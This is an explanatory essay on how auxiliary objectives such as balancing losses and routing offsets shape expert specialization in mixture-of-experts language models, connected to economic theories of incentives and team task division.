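# How auxiliary training objectives shape the division of labour inside neural networks

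## Experts, routers and the losses added for engineering reasons

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how badly it does its task. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gives the true next token a low probability. Engineers usually add penalties and limits, called auxiliary objectives, to keep training stable or the hardware busy. These objectives change the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves each weight, or change which data each part of the network receives. Although they don't specify what any part should do, they can therefore affect which part ends up with which job, and how easily a person can later work out what that job is.

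Division of labour is easiest to study in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models because their parts have defined boundaries. An MoE layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that picks a few experts for each token. Most of the leading open language models of 2026 use this design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). The design is attractive because it saves computation. DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026).

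### What happens to a token

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has a hidden state x, a vector that often has a few thousand entries. In an ordinary (or "dense") model, each layer includes a single feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces this network with N experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights.

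The router holds one vector rᵢ for each expert i, and scores the expert by a dot product, zᵢ = rᵢ·x. A high score means that the hidden state points in the direction that the router associates with that expert. A softmax function then turns the N scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. Each selected expert computes its output Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds these outputs together, weighted by the router:

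y = Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x), summing over the k selected experts only

Suppose there are four experts and k = 2, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer runs experts 1 and 2 and skips the others. Many models rescale the two chosen experts' probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the weights gᵢ 0.73 and 0.27. The model then adds the result y to the token's hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer.

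In DeepSeek-V3 and the models that Hernanz trains, a sigmoid function maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so one expert's value does not depend on the others. The ratio k/N is the routing sparsity, and a lower ratio means sparser routing. By Li's figures, the 2024 Mixtral model picked 2 of 8 experts, a ratio of 0.25. Kimi K2, from 2025, picks 8 of 384, or about 0.02.

Some layers also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *DeepSeekMoE* that tokens sent to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar, and that without shared experts, several routed experts will each learn their own copy of it. Putting this knowledge in shared experts lets the routed experts differ more. The layer's output is then the sum of the shared experts' outputs plus the weighted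 sum above. The 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekMoE has 2 shared experts and 64 routed ones, of which each token uses 6. Li points out that Qwen3-235B has 128 routed experts and no shared ones.

### Two reasons for even load

An expert's load is the share of all token assignments that it receives. With N experts, an equal share is 1/N. Engineers want loads close to 1/N for two reasons, which lead to different requirements.

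When the router sends a token to experts 1 and 2, only those two contribute to the output, so only their weights get a gradient from that token. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive that the router's vectors for unselected experts also get no gradient from the prediction loss. All the weights are random at the start of training, and some experts happen to score slightly higher than others. These experts receive more tokens and improve faster. Choosing them then lowers the loss, so training raises their scores further and they receive still more tokens. This feedback can lead to routing collapse, in which a few experts receive most tokens and the rest stay undertrained.

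Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained models without any balancing and measured how far this goes. Their yardstick was MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

A MaxVio of zero means that every expert receives its fair share of tokens. In the largest configuration, each token used 8 of 64 experts. An expert selected by every token would have eight times its fair share, so MaxVio could not exceed 7. It ended between 6.1 and 6.4. Between 16% and 24% of the experts received less than a hundredth of their fair share, and about half received less than a quarter of it. There was only one such run per data mixture, and halfway through, the training text switched to computer code alone, which disturbs any router. The switch does not explain all of the imbalance, because MaxVio had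 already reached 5.1 before it in the run that began on books.

The problem also occurs in large commercial runs, even with balancing. Hernanz collects several cases from technical reports. In preliminary runs of the model Laguna M.1, under one setting of the optimizer (the algorithm that applies the gradients), experts began to collapse layer by layer after about 450 billion tokens, until training diverged. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer had about 12 times its fair share after 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2.

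The other reason is speed. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the experts of a layer over many devices. Each device processes the tokens for its own experts and sends back the results, and the next layer cannot start until the slowest device has finished. If four experts are on four devices and 1,000 tokens each go to one expert, even loads give every device 250 tokens. With loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, MaxVio is 1.8, and the layer takes about 2.8 times as long because one device handles 700 tokens while the other three are mostly idle.

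*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, a 2026 paper, lists collapse and uneven computation as distinct problems. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are on one device and experts 3 and 4 are on another. Loads of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 divide the work equally between the devices, but experts 2 and 4 never learn anything. Loads of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 also divide the work equally between the devices, and every expert is used, though the loads are far from even across experts.

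Dai and colleagues built this distinction into their method. They used one penalty for uneven load across experts, to prevent collapse, and another for uneven load across devices. For large distributed models, they recommended a small expert penalty and a larger device penalty, because they held that strict evenness among experts hurts the model. When they trained the 16-billion-parameter model, they kept all the experts of a layer on one device. This removed the hardware reason for the device penalty, so they dropped it and kept only a very weak expert penalty.

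Speed can also be improved without changing training. Li notes that DeepSeek-V3 runs extra copies of its most heavily used experts when it serves users, which spreads the work without changing which expert each token goes to. Preventing collapse requires only that every expert gets enough tokens to learn from. So neither goal strictly requires equal shares for all experts, but equal shares are an easy target to write down and serve both goals.

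### The balancing loss

Routers do not usually reach even loads by themselves, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of MoE configurations, observes. The classic remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty on uneven load that engineers add to the prediction loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave it the form that became standard:

balancing loss = N·Σ fᵢ·Pᵢ, summing over all N experts

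Here fᵢ is the load of expert i, the fraction of assignments it received, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. The two usually rise and fall together, and these examples treat them as equal to keep the arithmetic simple. With four experts and even load, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, so each product is 0.0625. The four products add up to 0.25, and multiplying by N = 4 gives a loss of 1. With loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the products are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.52, and the loss is 2.08. If everything went to one expert, the loss would be 4. The factor N makes the loss 1 at perfect balance, however many experts a layer has.

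The loss multiplies fᵢ by Pᵢ instead of squaring the load because fᵢ is a count. A tiny change in the router's weights usually changes no selection, so the count has no useful gradient. Pᵢ varies smoothly and does have one. fᵢ acts as a fixed coefficient on the probability of expert i, so training moves probability from experts with high counts to experts with low counts. In the uneven example, shifting 0.03 of average probability from expert 1 to the others, with the counts held fixed, lowers the loss from 2.08 to about 2.01. The gradient reaches the router directly, through the same backward pass as the gradient for predicting text.

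A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, and Dai and colleagues used 0.001 for their 16-billion-parameter model. The load stays uneven if the coefficient is too small, but setting it too high makes the model worse at its actual task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes this harm to balancing gradients that conflict with specialization.

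Both fᵢ and Pᵢ are averages over a set of tokens called the balancing scope. This may be a single sequence of text, a micro-batch (the data one device handles at once) or the global batch (all the data used for one weight update). With a narrow scope, the loss pushes the router to spread the tokens of even a single document across all the experts.

### The routing bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a way to even out the load without a balancing gradient. Each expert gets an offset bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest sum of score and offset. After every batch a simple rule adjusts the offsets:

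bᵢ ← bᵢ + u·sign(1/N − fᵢ)

The sign function returns +1 for an expert below its fair share and −1 for one above it, so each update raises an underused expert's offset by a fixed step u and lowers an overused expert's offset by the same amount. Wang and colleagues tried three step sizes and chose 0.001. The offset affects only which experts the router picks. The weights gᵢ on those experts' outputs still come from the original scores. No gradient passes through the offset, so the prediction loss alone still trains the router's parameters.

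With loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first update lowers b₁ to −0.001 and raises the other three offsets to +0.001, which changes the gap between expert 1 and the rest by 0.002. If the router scores expert 1 higher by 0.1 for every token, the rule needs about 50 batches to cancel that preference. The offset only counteracts the preference, which remains in the router. The rule uses counts from the previous batch because counts from the current text would depend partly on later tokens, so the routing of earlier tokens would leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict.

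This method is called bias balancing, or auxiliary-loss-free balancing. The second name can mislead. The method has no loss term, but its offset is still a constraint meant to keep the load even, so it is still an auxiliary objective in the broad sense.

Accounts differ on which balancing method prevails. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard loss dominant, but the models it names are mostly older. In Hernanz's inventory of recent releases, only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next depends on a balancing loss alone, among the models whose balancer he could identify. MiMo-V2.6 relies on the offset, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 combine it with a balancing loss, and Kimi K3 sets its offsets directly from the router scores of the previous batch. The inventory is the better guide to new open models, and it shows that many of them use both mechanisms, which makes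 it harder to trace an expert's role to either one.

A capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert may process in a batch. In the Switch Transformer, any token over the cap skips the expert and passes to the next layer unchanged. The router z-loss penalizes large router scores to keep training numerically stable, not to balance load across experts. A sparsity penalty is a loss term or constraint that keeps most of a network's activations or weights at zero, and engineers apply it to networks with and without experts.

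### What "division of labour" can mean

When components have recognisable roles, people who audit or debug a model can find the one behind a given behaviour faster, and can repair a few experts instead of retraining the whole model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make this case in *The Expert Strikes Back*, but also warn against trusting labels too much, since a short description can hide how much an expert's behaviour depends on the prompt or on other experts.

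But researchers mean several things by a role, and they measure them differently.

**Routing by domain.** The most familiar idea is that different kinds of text use different experts: code goes here, law goes there. The usual name is domain specialization. Hou and Yurtsever measure it by routing mutual information, which expresses how much the choice of expert reveals about the domain of the text:

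I = H(expert) − average over domains of H(expert, within one domain)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For four equally likely experts it is ln 4, or about 1.39. If half the text is code, split evenly between experts 1 and 2, and half is law, split evenly between experts 3 and 4, then the entropy within each domain is ln 2, and I = ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69. That is the maximum for two equally common domains, because knowing which expert was used identifies the domain. If both domains use all four experts evenly, I is zero.

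The test used 256 passages from each of seven domains, so the maximum score is ln 7, about 1.95. Shuffling the domain labels, as a check for false signals, lowered the score to 0.0007. OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, scores about 7% of the maximum. The measure has two weaknesses. A collapsed router also scores low, because its choice of expert varies too little to carry much information, so one has to check the load as well. The measure also depends on which domains the researcher chooses, so a test that covers only code and law would not detect an expert that separates verbs from nouns.

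An expert might instead perform one distinct operation wherever it is needed. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To find such roles, they first collect the passages in which an expert contributes most to the hidden state. They measure this contribution as the length of the expert's output vector times its router weight, because a selected expert may still output something close to zero. A language model reads 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert's output promotes where its contribution peaks, and writes a one-sentence label. A second model then receives the label and 20 held-out passages and has to identify which passages fit the label. The expert was active in ten of them, and different experts from the same layer were active in the other ten.

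The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of active passages the scorer found with the share of its picks that were right. A perfect score is 1. A scorer that answers "fits" every time gets 0.67 on such a balanced set, so a score of 0.7 is close to worthless.

Even a good label describes only when an expert is active, so Herbst and colleagues also checked its effect on the model's output. They used the label to write new sentences in which the expert should push the model towards a particular word, then compared the expert's contribution to that word with those of the other experts in the layer.

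An expert may perform an identifiable operation that three others perform equally well, so testing whether it is irreplaceable requires removing it. Dai and colleagues blocked the highest-scoring experts for each token, let the router choose from the rest, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. A large rise means that the next-ranked experts could not replace them. The researchers also switched off the shared expert and activated one more routed expert to keep the amount of computation the same, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. Full functional specialization requires both an identifiable operation and irreplaceability. Removal shows that an expert matters but not what it does, so the labelling test is needed too.

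**Monosemantic neurons.** The last meaning concerns the neurons inside an expert. A feed-forward network first computes a long list of intermediate values, its neurons, and then combines them into an output. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. With two neurons, for example, each feature is a direction in a plane. Two features can have an axis each, but three also fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then helps represent more than one feature, and the features interfere with one another a little, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be almost perpendicular,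 so any two features interfere only slightly.

A k-sparse probe tests for this, where k is the number of neurons, not the number of experts a router selects. Herbst and colleagues took 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half with the concept and half without. For a given expert, they kept only the tokens the router had sent to it. They ranked the expert's neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the concept, fitted a simple classifier to the top k, and scored it on held-out tokens. If one neuron predicts the concept about as well as 64 do, the expert has something close to a dedicated neuron for it, whereas a score that climbs steadily with k means the expert spreads the concept over many neurons.

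The probe also has limits. The result reported for each concept comes from the best expert in the best layer, so it is a maximum rather than a typical value. A neuron that tracks a concept well may also respond to something absent from the test tokens.

All of these measures except the first treat a single expert, or something inside it, as the unit, which may be too small. Dai and colleagues calculated that a layer that picks 8 experts out of 64 has over 4.4 billion possible combinations, against 120 for one that picks 2 out of 16. Li suggests that groups of experts that activate together may be easier to interpret than any one expert.

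### High on one measure, low on another

Three hypothetical layers each have four experts and send each token to one of them. The text is half code and half law, and the load is split evenly among the experts in all three layers.

In layer A, experts 1 and 2 handle code, and experts 3 and 4 handle law. Within each pair, the two experts are near-copies that divide their tokens arbitrarily. In layer B, each expert performs a different operation: closing brackets and quotation marks, continuing numbers, completing words from their first half, or choosing what follows a conjunction. Code and law happen to need the four operations equally often. In layer C, tokens go to experts at random.

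| Invented layer | MaxVio | Routing mutual information | F1 of the best label | Damage from removing one expert | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: by subject, in duplicate | 0 | 0.69 (maximum) | 0.86 | small | polysemantic |
| B: by operation | 0 | 0 | near 1 | large | mostly monosemantic |
| C: at random | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | small | polysemantic |

Layer A has the highest possible mutual information, yet removing any one of its experts would have little effect, because its twin would take over. The layer's neurons can be as mixed as those of a dense model, since "code" covers many unrelated concepts. The label "processes code" scores 0.86 for expert 1, because it fits all ten active passages and wrongly fits only about a third of the others, those from expert 2. An expert can therefore have a respectable label score and still add nothing of its own. Such twins are plausible, since Li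 describes upcycling, in which engineers build an MoE model by copying one trained feed-forward network into several experts, which then have to diverge during further training.

Layer B is the reverse. Someone who looked only at domains would conclude that its experts have no roles. Shared experts show the same mismatch in real models. They process every token, so their use carries no information about the domain, but the rise from 1.808 to 2.414 shows how much one model depended on its shared expert.

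Load in layer C is as even as in the other two layers, but its experts have no distinct roles. Each receives the same mixture of text and learns roughly the same things. Even load is therefore not evidence of specialization on any of the four measures.

Uneven load is not evidence against a division of labour either. Suppose a layer serves text that is 70% English and 10% each Welsh, Basque and Maltese, and gives each language its own expert. The labour is clearly divided, but the loads are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the balancing loss is 2.08, and training will push against this arrangement as hard as it would against a collapsing router with the same loads.

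## What incentive theory says about dividing tasks in a team

In the layer with one expert per language, a penalty on something easy to count worked against a sensible division of labour. Firms have a similar problem when managers reward the output they can count and employees neglect the rest. Economists have worked out when this happens and how an employer should divide tasks in response. Their results depend on assumptions about people, such as that they dislike risk, which may not hold for experts in a network.

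### Paying for the part that can be measured

The standard analysis is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In its model, an employer cannot see how an employee spends the day, only noisy measures of some of the results. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. The employee decides how much time to give each task, and dislikes both long hours and uncertain pay. In the version the paper uses most, how tiring the work is depends only on total hours, so time spent on one task makes time on every other task more tiring. Economists call such tasks substitutes.

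The employee works on a task until the commission for one more hour only just makes up for the burden of working it. That burden is the same for every task, so the employee spends all their time on whichever task pays best.

Suppose a teacher willingly works 8 hours a day for a fixed wage. Beyond that, the extra hourly pay needed to keep the teacher working rises steadily from zero, by $5 for each additional hour, so it reaches $10 after ten hours. The school asks for 4 hours on basic skills, which tests measure, and 4 hours on encouraging curiosity, which nothing measures, and the teacher has no reason to refuse. The school then offers a bonus of $10 for each hour spent on basic skills. The teacher now works 10 hours and spends all of them on basic skills, because an hour on curiosity earns no bonus. Even a bonus of $1 an hour would have eliminated the time spent on curiosity, while adding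 only 12 minutes of work a day.

If the school needs both activities, it does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any case in which the unmeasured activity is essential, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although commercial clients often do. Commercial clients can specify and check the quality of the work, so they can tell if a builder has rushed it.

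The switch is so complete because the two tasks are perfect substitutes. For the general case, the best commission on the measured task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + risk term)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much time the unmeasured task loses when the measured task gains an hour. The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the employee's dislike of risk. Suppose a school values an extra hour on basic skills at $20 and an extra hour on curiosity at $30. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of curiosity, the numerator is 20 − 15 = $5. If it displaces a full hour, the numerator is −$10, and the school should discourage extra drilling.

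The ratio can also be negative, in which case the tasks are complements. Work on one makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task increases work on both.

### Who should do which task

An employer can also avoid the conflict by giving the tasks to different people. To study this, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume two identical employees and many very small tasks, which the employer can group in any way. The employer measures each task separately, with independent errors. The more total hours a person works, the more burdensome each additional hour becomes. The employer wants a certain amount of time spent on every task at the lowest cost, including compensation to the employees for risky pay.

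**One person per task (Proposition 5).** Suppose Ann and Ben share ten one-hour tasks, with Ann working 24 minutes on each and Ben 36. The employer could instead give Ann four whole tasks and Ben six. Ann would still work 4 hours and Ben 6, every task would still get its hour, and the same commission rates would still make the hours worthwhile. But each noisy measure would affect only one person's pay, whereas under sharing all ten affected both, so the employer would have to compensate them for less risk. The same rearrangement improves any plan with shared tasks, so no such plan can be optimal.

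**Separating hard-to-measure from easy-to-measure tasks (Proposition 6).** When one person works longer hours than the other, the hard-to-measure tasks should go to the person with shorter hours and weaker incentives. Suppose Ben works longer than Ann. Extra hours are then harder for him, so he needs a higher commission on every task. Compensation for risk grows with the square of the commission, multiplied by the noise in measuring the task. If Ann's commission is 1, Ben's is 2, and the noise of two tasks is 9 and 1, the total compensation for risk is 1²·9 + 2²·1 = 13 when Ann takes the noisier task and 1²·1 + 2²·9 = 37 when Ben does. The exact criterion for sorting tasks is the noise per hour of work.

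If some tasks are harder to measure than others, two identical people should not work equal hours (Proposition 7). Suppose Ann and Ben differ only in their jobs, with noise of 9 in Ann's and 1 in Ben's. If they work equal hours at a rate of 1.5 each, the risk costs 1.5²·(9 + 1) = 22.5. Shifting a little work to Ben, so that the rates become 1.4 and 1.6, lowers this to 1.4²·9 + 1.6²·1 = 20.2, ignoring the small amount of noise that moves with the work. The cost of effort barely changes, because Ben's extra time costs about as much as Ann's free time saves.

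Holmstrom and Milgrom call this a first pass and list several caveats. The one that matters most for neural networks concerns the size of tasks. They write that when tasks are large and differ in length, the need to equalize workloads "may reverse some of our conclusions". If tasks take 5, 3, 1 and 1 hours, the only equal division between two workers is the 5-hour task against the other three, regardless of which tasks are easy to measure. Because each extra hour of work costs a worker more than the last, an uneven division may cost more than sorting tasks by ease of measurement saves.

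### Teams with a common goal

Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) assumes no conflict of interest. All members want the same outcome but know different things, and the problem is to decide what each member should observe and do in response. Members specialize because their information differs. If the payoff is smooth and concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak, then a plan that no member can improve by changing only their own part is the best plan overall. If the payoff has several peaks, the team can get stuck on a low one.

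Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) reintroduces conflicting interests. When members share a joint output and nobody can observe individual contributions, a member who works harder makes all of the extra effort but receives only part of the gain. Everyone works too little, however they divide the output among themselves. This is a reason to give people jobs with separately measurable results. Itoh's *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (1991) lets employees work on each other's tasks and finds that the employer should want either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, but not a small amount of help. Becker and Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) argues that people get better at their work by narrowing it, but that more specialists are harder to coordinate. Specialization should stop when the added difficulty of coordination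 offsets the gain from narrowing jobs further.

*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) simulates agents that share a goal and face coordination costs. Each agent's skills form a bell curve on a circle of possible operations. The area under each curve is fixed, so an agent with a wide range produces little of any one thing. The curves add up to a joint output, and gradient descent moves and reshapes them to reduce the shortfall from a given demand. Like the parts of a neural network, the agents have no interests of their own.

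Skills became more diverse as the number of agents grew, up to a plateau. The plateau tended to be higher when demand was more varied (a correlation of 0.90 across eight demand patterns). Diversity also rose with the size of the cooperating group. This was tested with eight agents and a demand with two peaks, where diversity could range from 0 to 7. When each agent tried to meet the whole demand alone, all became similar generalists, with a diversity of 0.18. Diversity rose to 0.97 when agents cooperated in pairs, about 1.2 in groups of four and 1.46 when all eight cooperated.

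In another run, Artis and colleagues penalised linked agents for differing from each other. The six agents formed two tightly linked clusters with a weak link between them. A moderate penalty made the members of each cluster alike while the clusters stayed different, and a high penalty made all six alike. As output became scarce, by contrast, the agents had to diversify. When it was plentiful, almost any mix of skills met the demand and the result depended on the random starting point.

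The "principle" in the title is partly built in, because the area under the curve is fixed and a broader curve must therefore be lower. The paper also acknowledges exceptions. Completely uniform demand needs only similar generalists, and demand with one narrow peak needs identical specialists. Still, the model shows that agents can divide labour without pay or private interest, as long as doing so lowers a shared loss.

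### Tokens that avoid crowded experts

Researchers have also applied economic models directly to routers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, treats routing as a congestion game, the kind of model that economists use for drivers choosing between roads. The tokens are the players. If expert i has quality qᵢ and receives a share μᵢ of the tokens, a token that goes there bears a cost of −qᵢ + γμᵢ. The coefficient γ sets how much crowding hurts. A further parameter, λ, sets how much the choices vary at random. In equilibrium, the shares satisfy

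μᵢ ∝ exp((qᵢ − γμᵢ)/λ)

The shares appear on both sides because the choices create crowding, which affects the choices. Mouzouni proves that there is always exactly one equilibrium.

If two experts have qualities of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, their shares without congestion are 0.73 and 0.27. With γ = 2, the better expert's share falls to 0.624. An ordinary softmax with a temperature of 2, which divides the qualities by 2, gives almost the same share, 0.622. A higher temperature makes the shares more equal. When the load is nearly even, congestion among N experts has nearly the same effect as raising the temperature from λ to λ + γ/N. One therefore cannot tell from the loads alone whether tokens are being routed away from crowded experts or the routing is just less sensitive to quality.

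Mouzouni fitted the model to 14 snapshots of OLMoE, from early in training to the released version, using 673 tokens of text and the router's average scores as a proxy for the experts' qualities. When both temperature and congestion could vary, the fit set congestion to zero in 223 of 224 combinations of layer and snapshot. A different fitting method found some congestion in 24 of the 224, but including it reduced the error by less than 0.002, far below the sampling noise of about 0.1. An earlier version of the paper reported that congestion rose sharply and then eased during training. Mouzouni withdrew that finding because adding the same constant to every router score changed the estimate, even though it has no effect on routing.

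Despite the zero, Mouzouni notes that training under a balancing loss may already have changed the router's scores, which the test takes as given. The model is also too simple to describe a division of labour, because it treats all tokens as interchangeable. Its best predictions of the load on new text were off by about twice the sampling noise, and Mouzouni attributes the gap to different kinds of tokens tending to go to different experts.

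An extended version of the game gives each kind of token its own qualities, though Mouzouni reports no fits for it. The crowding penalty is the same for every kind, so it cancels out in comparisons between kinds. If code tokens favour expert 1 over expert 2 more strongly than law tokens do, congestion does not change that difference. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) contains the same result for an offset shared by all tokens. The offset can change the load and the selected experts, but not the differences between groups in their relative preferences.

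### Routing offsets as prices

These relative preferences determine which tokens move when an offset changes. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, start from an assignment problem in which each token must go to k experts, each expert must receive the same number of tokens, and the total router score should be as high as possible. Solving this exactly for every layer and batch would take too long. A standard shortcut replaces the equal-load requirement with an adjustment to each expert's score, then corrects the adjustments until the loads are even. Han and Zhong show that bias balancing performs one step of this procedure per batch.

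They call the offsets dual variables. An economist would call them prices, with a lower offset meaning a higher price. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) uses the term "shadow prices" for the equivalent quantities in a related problem, routing requests among several copies of a model.

Suppose four tokens each need one of two experts:

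| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Code B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Law A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Law B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Expert 1 has the higher score for every token, so without an offset all four tokens go there. Subtracting 0.45 from expert 1's scores moves the two law tokens to expert 2. The total original score falls from 3.0 to 2.5, the smallest loss that an even split allows. Expert 2 gets the law tokens because its disadvantage is smallest on them, which economists call comparative advantage. In this example, the offset creates a division by domain. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that some set of offsets supports every optimal balanced assignment.

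Prices that equalise load can also make roles less distinct. In the layer with one expert per language, 70% of the text is English, but the English expert can take only 25% of the total. The remaining English text, 45% of the total, must go to the Welsh, Basque and Maltese experts. Each of them then processes more English (15%) than its own language (10%). Prices determine which English tokens move, favouring those for which the change of expert does least harm, but they cannot prevent the mixing because the load target requires it. This is an inference from the assignment problem, and it suggests that the effect on roles depends on how closely equal shares match the natural sizes of the tasks.

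Han and Zhong prove that, if the scores stay fixed and the step is small enough, every expert's load ends up within N − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. In their training runs, with 64 experts and 24,576 tokens per expert, that is about 0.3% of the target. Scores keep changing in real training, and for that case they assume that each token's score for an expert is an independent random draw from that expert's own distribution. This assumption excludes lasting kinds of token, such as code, that suit some experts better than others, so the proofs cover how much work each expert gets but not what kind.

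Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PMR*, built a router with explicit congestion prices. The router compares each token with learned reference patterns, called prototypes, then uses a table of how strongly each prototype favours each expert. It subtracts an expert's price from all of that expert's entries in the table. The price rises when the expert's load is above a tolerance band and falls when it is below, in proportion to the gap. Unlike the offset in ordinary bias balancing, the price also changes the weights on the experts' outputs.

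In a model with 432 million parameters, replacing a balancing loss with prices raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.78% to 39.37%. Scores fell on three of the seven, and there is only one score per configuration, so this is weak evidence that prices are better. In a test more relevant to roles, Wang, Huang and colleagues set the prices to zero in two trained models and left everything else unchanged. Load became less even in every layer of both models, but expert probabilities varied more between tokens in one model and less in the other. The test used only two passages of 1,024 tokens, but the second model is a counterexample to the idea that balancing prices always make routing more uniform.

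### Experts that compete for data

The experts themselves can also be the players. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, give each expert a position in a space of prompt traits, such as how strongly a prompt resembles a jailbreak or a privacy request. Experts close to a prompt receive a larger share of its training signal, and each expert moves to increase its total share. All the experts may start at the same point. With a bell-shaped influence around each position, they drift apart if

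(N − 2)/(N − 1) · (variance of the prompts)/(reach of an expert)² > 1

where the variance is taken along the direction in which the prompts differ most. Seven experts separate once their reach is below about 0.91 standard deviations. Two experts never do, since the left side is then zero, much as two rival shops may both settle in the town centre.

Two similar components may stay together when they compete for a share, but separate when a common loss rewards them for handling different inputs. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes a tiny model in which two experts, each able to fit only a straight line, learn a target that follows one line for negative inputs and another for positive ones. Trained together, the experts split the inputs near zero. When the researchers added a large fixed bias towards one expert, the router sent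 every input to it and the error rose.

Lovett and colleagues used their game to train seven adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model. In one version of the trait space, the adapter with the largest share was also the best at predicting the text on about 90% of new prompts. When they shuffled the shares across prompts, this fell to about 15%, close to the one in seven expected by chance. They also traced harmful answers to one adapter and retrained only that one, which cut the success rate of attacks on a standard test from 51% to 2%. The roles were this easy to find because they had fixed in advance which data each adapter would learn from. With an ordinary MoE router, roles may not be as easy to find.

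### Which results carry over to experts

Experts in an MoE layer differ from employees in almost every respect that matters to Holmstrom and Milgrom. An expert performs the same calculation for every token it receives, so it cannot withhold effort. It has no private cost of working and no dislike of risk, and training adjusts its weights directly, using the gradient of a common loss. These differences don't all hold when experts have separate owners. *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets* (2026), for example, models a market in which each expert has a cost of taking part. Experts within a single model more closely resemble Marschak and Radner's team. These economists wrote about people, so the conclusions below are inferences from their assumptions.

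Propositions 5 and 6 do not carry over to neural networks. If Ann and Ben did not dislike risk, giving each of them whole tasks would save nothing. Most MoE layers are designed to have several experts process each token, which violates Proposition 5. There may still be good reasons to avoid overlap, such as the capacity wasted on duplicate knowledge, but they have nothing to do with incentives. Proposition 6 has no clear counterpart, because the prediction loss is calculated in the same way for every token, whichever expert handles it.

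Part of Proposition 7's conclusion carries over to neural networks, but its proof does not. Similar components can end up with different roles because a joint loss is lower when they differ, as in the two-expert model and the simulations by Artis and colleagues. However, Ann and Ben also ended up with different amounts of work. A balancing loss discourages this, so experts can still differ in the kind of work they do but much less in the amount.

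Free-riding is not a problem for experts either, because the gradient adjusts each selected expert according to its full effect on the loss. A firm whose members divide a fixed output cannot pay everyone on that basis, because the payments would exceed what there is to share, but gradients don't have to sum to a fixed total. Coordination does take time, because tokens have to be sent between devices. But that time is not part of the prediction loss, so it can influence what experts learn only if engineers add a penalty or limit that reflects it.

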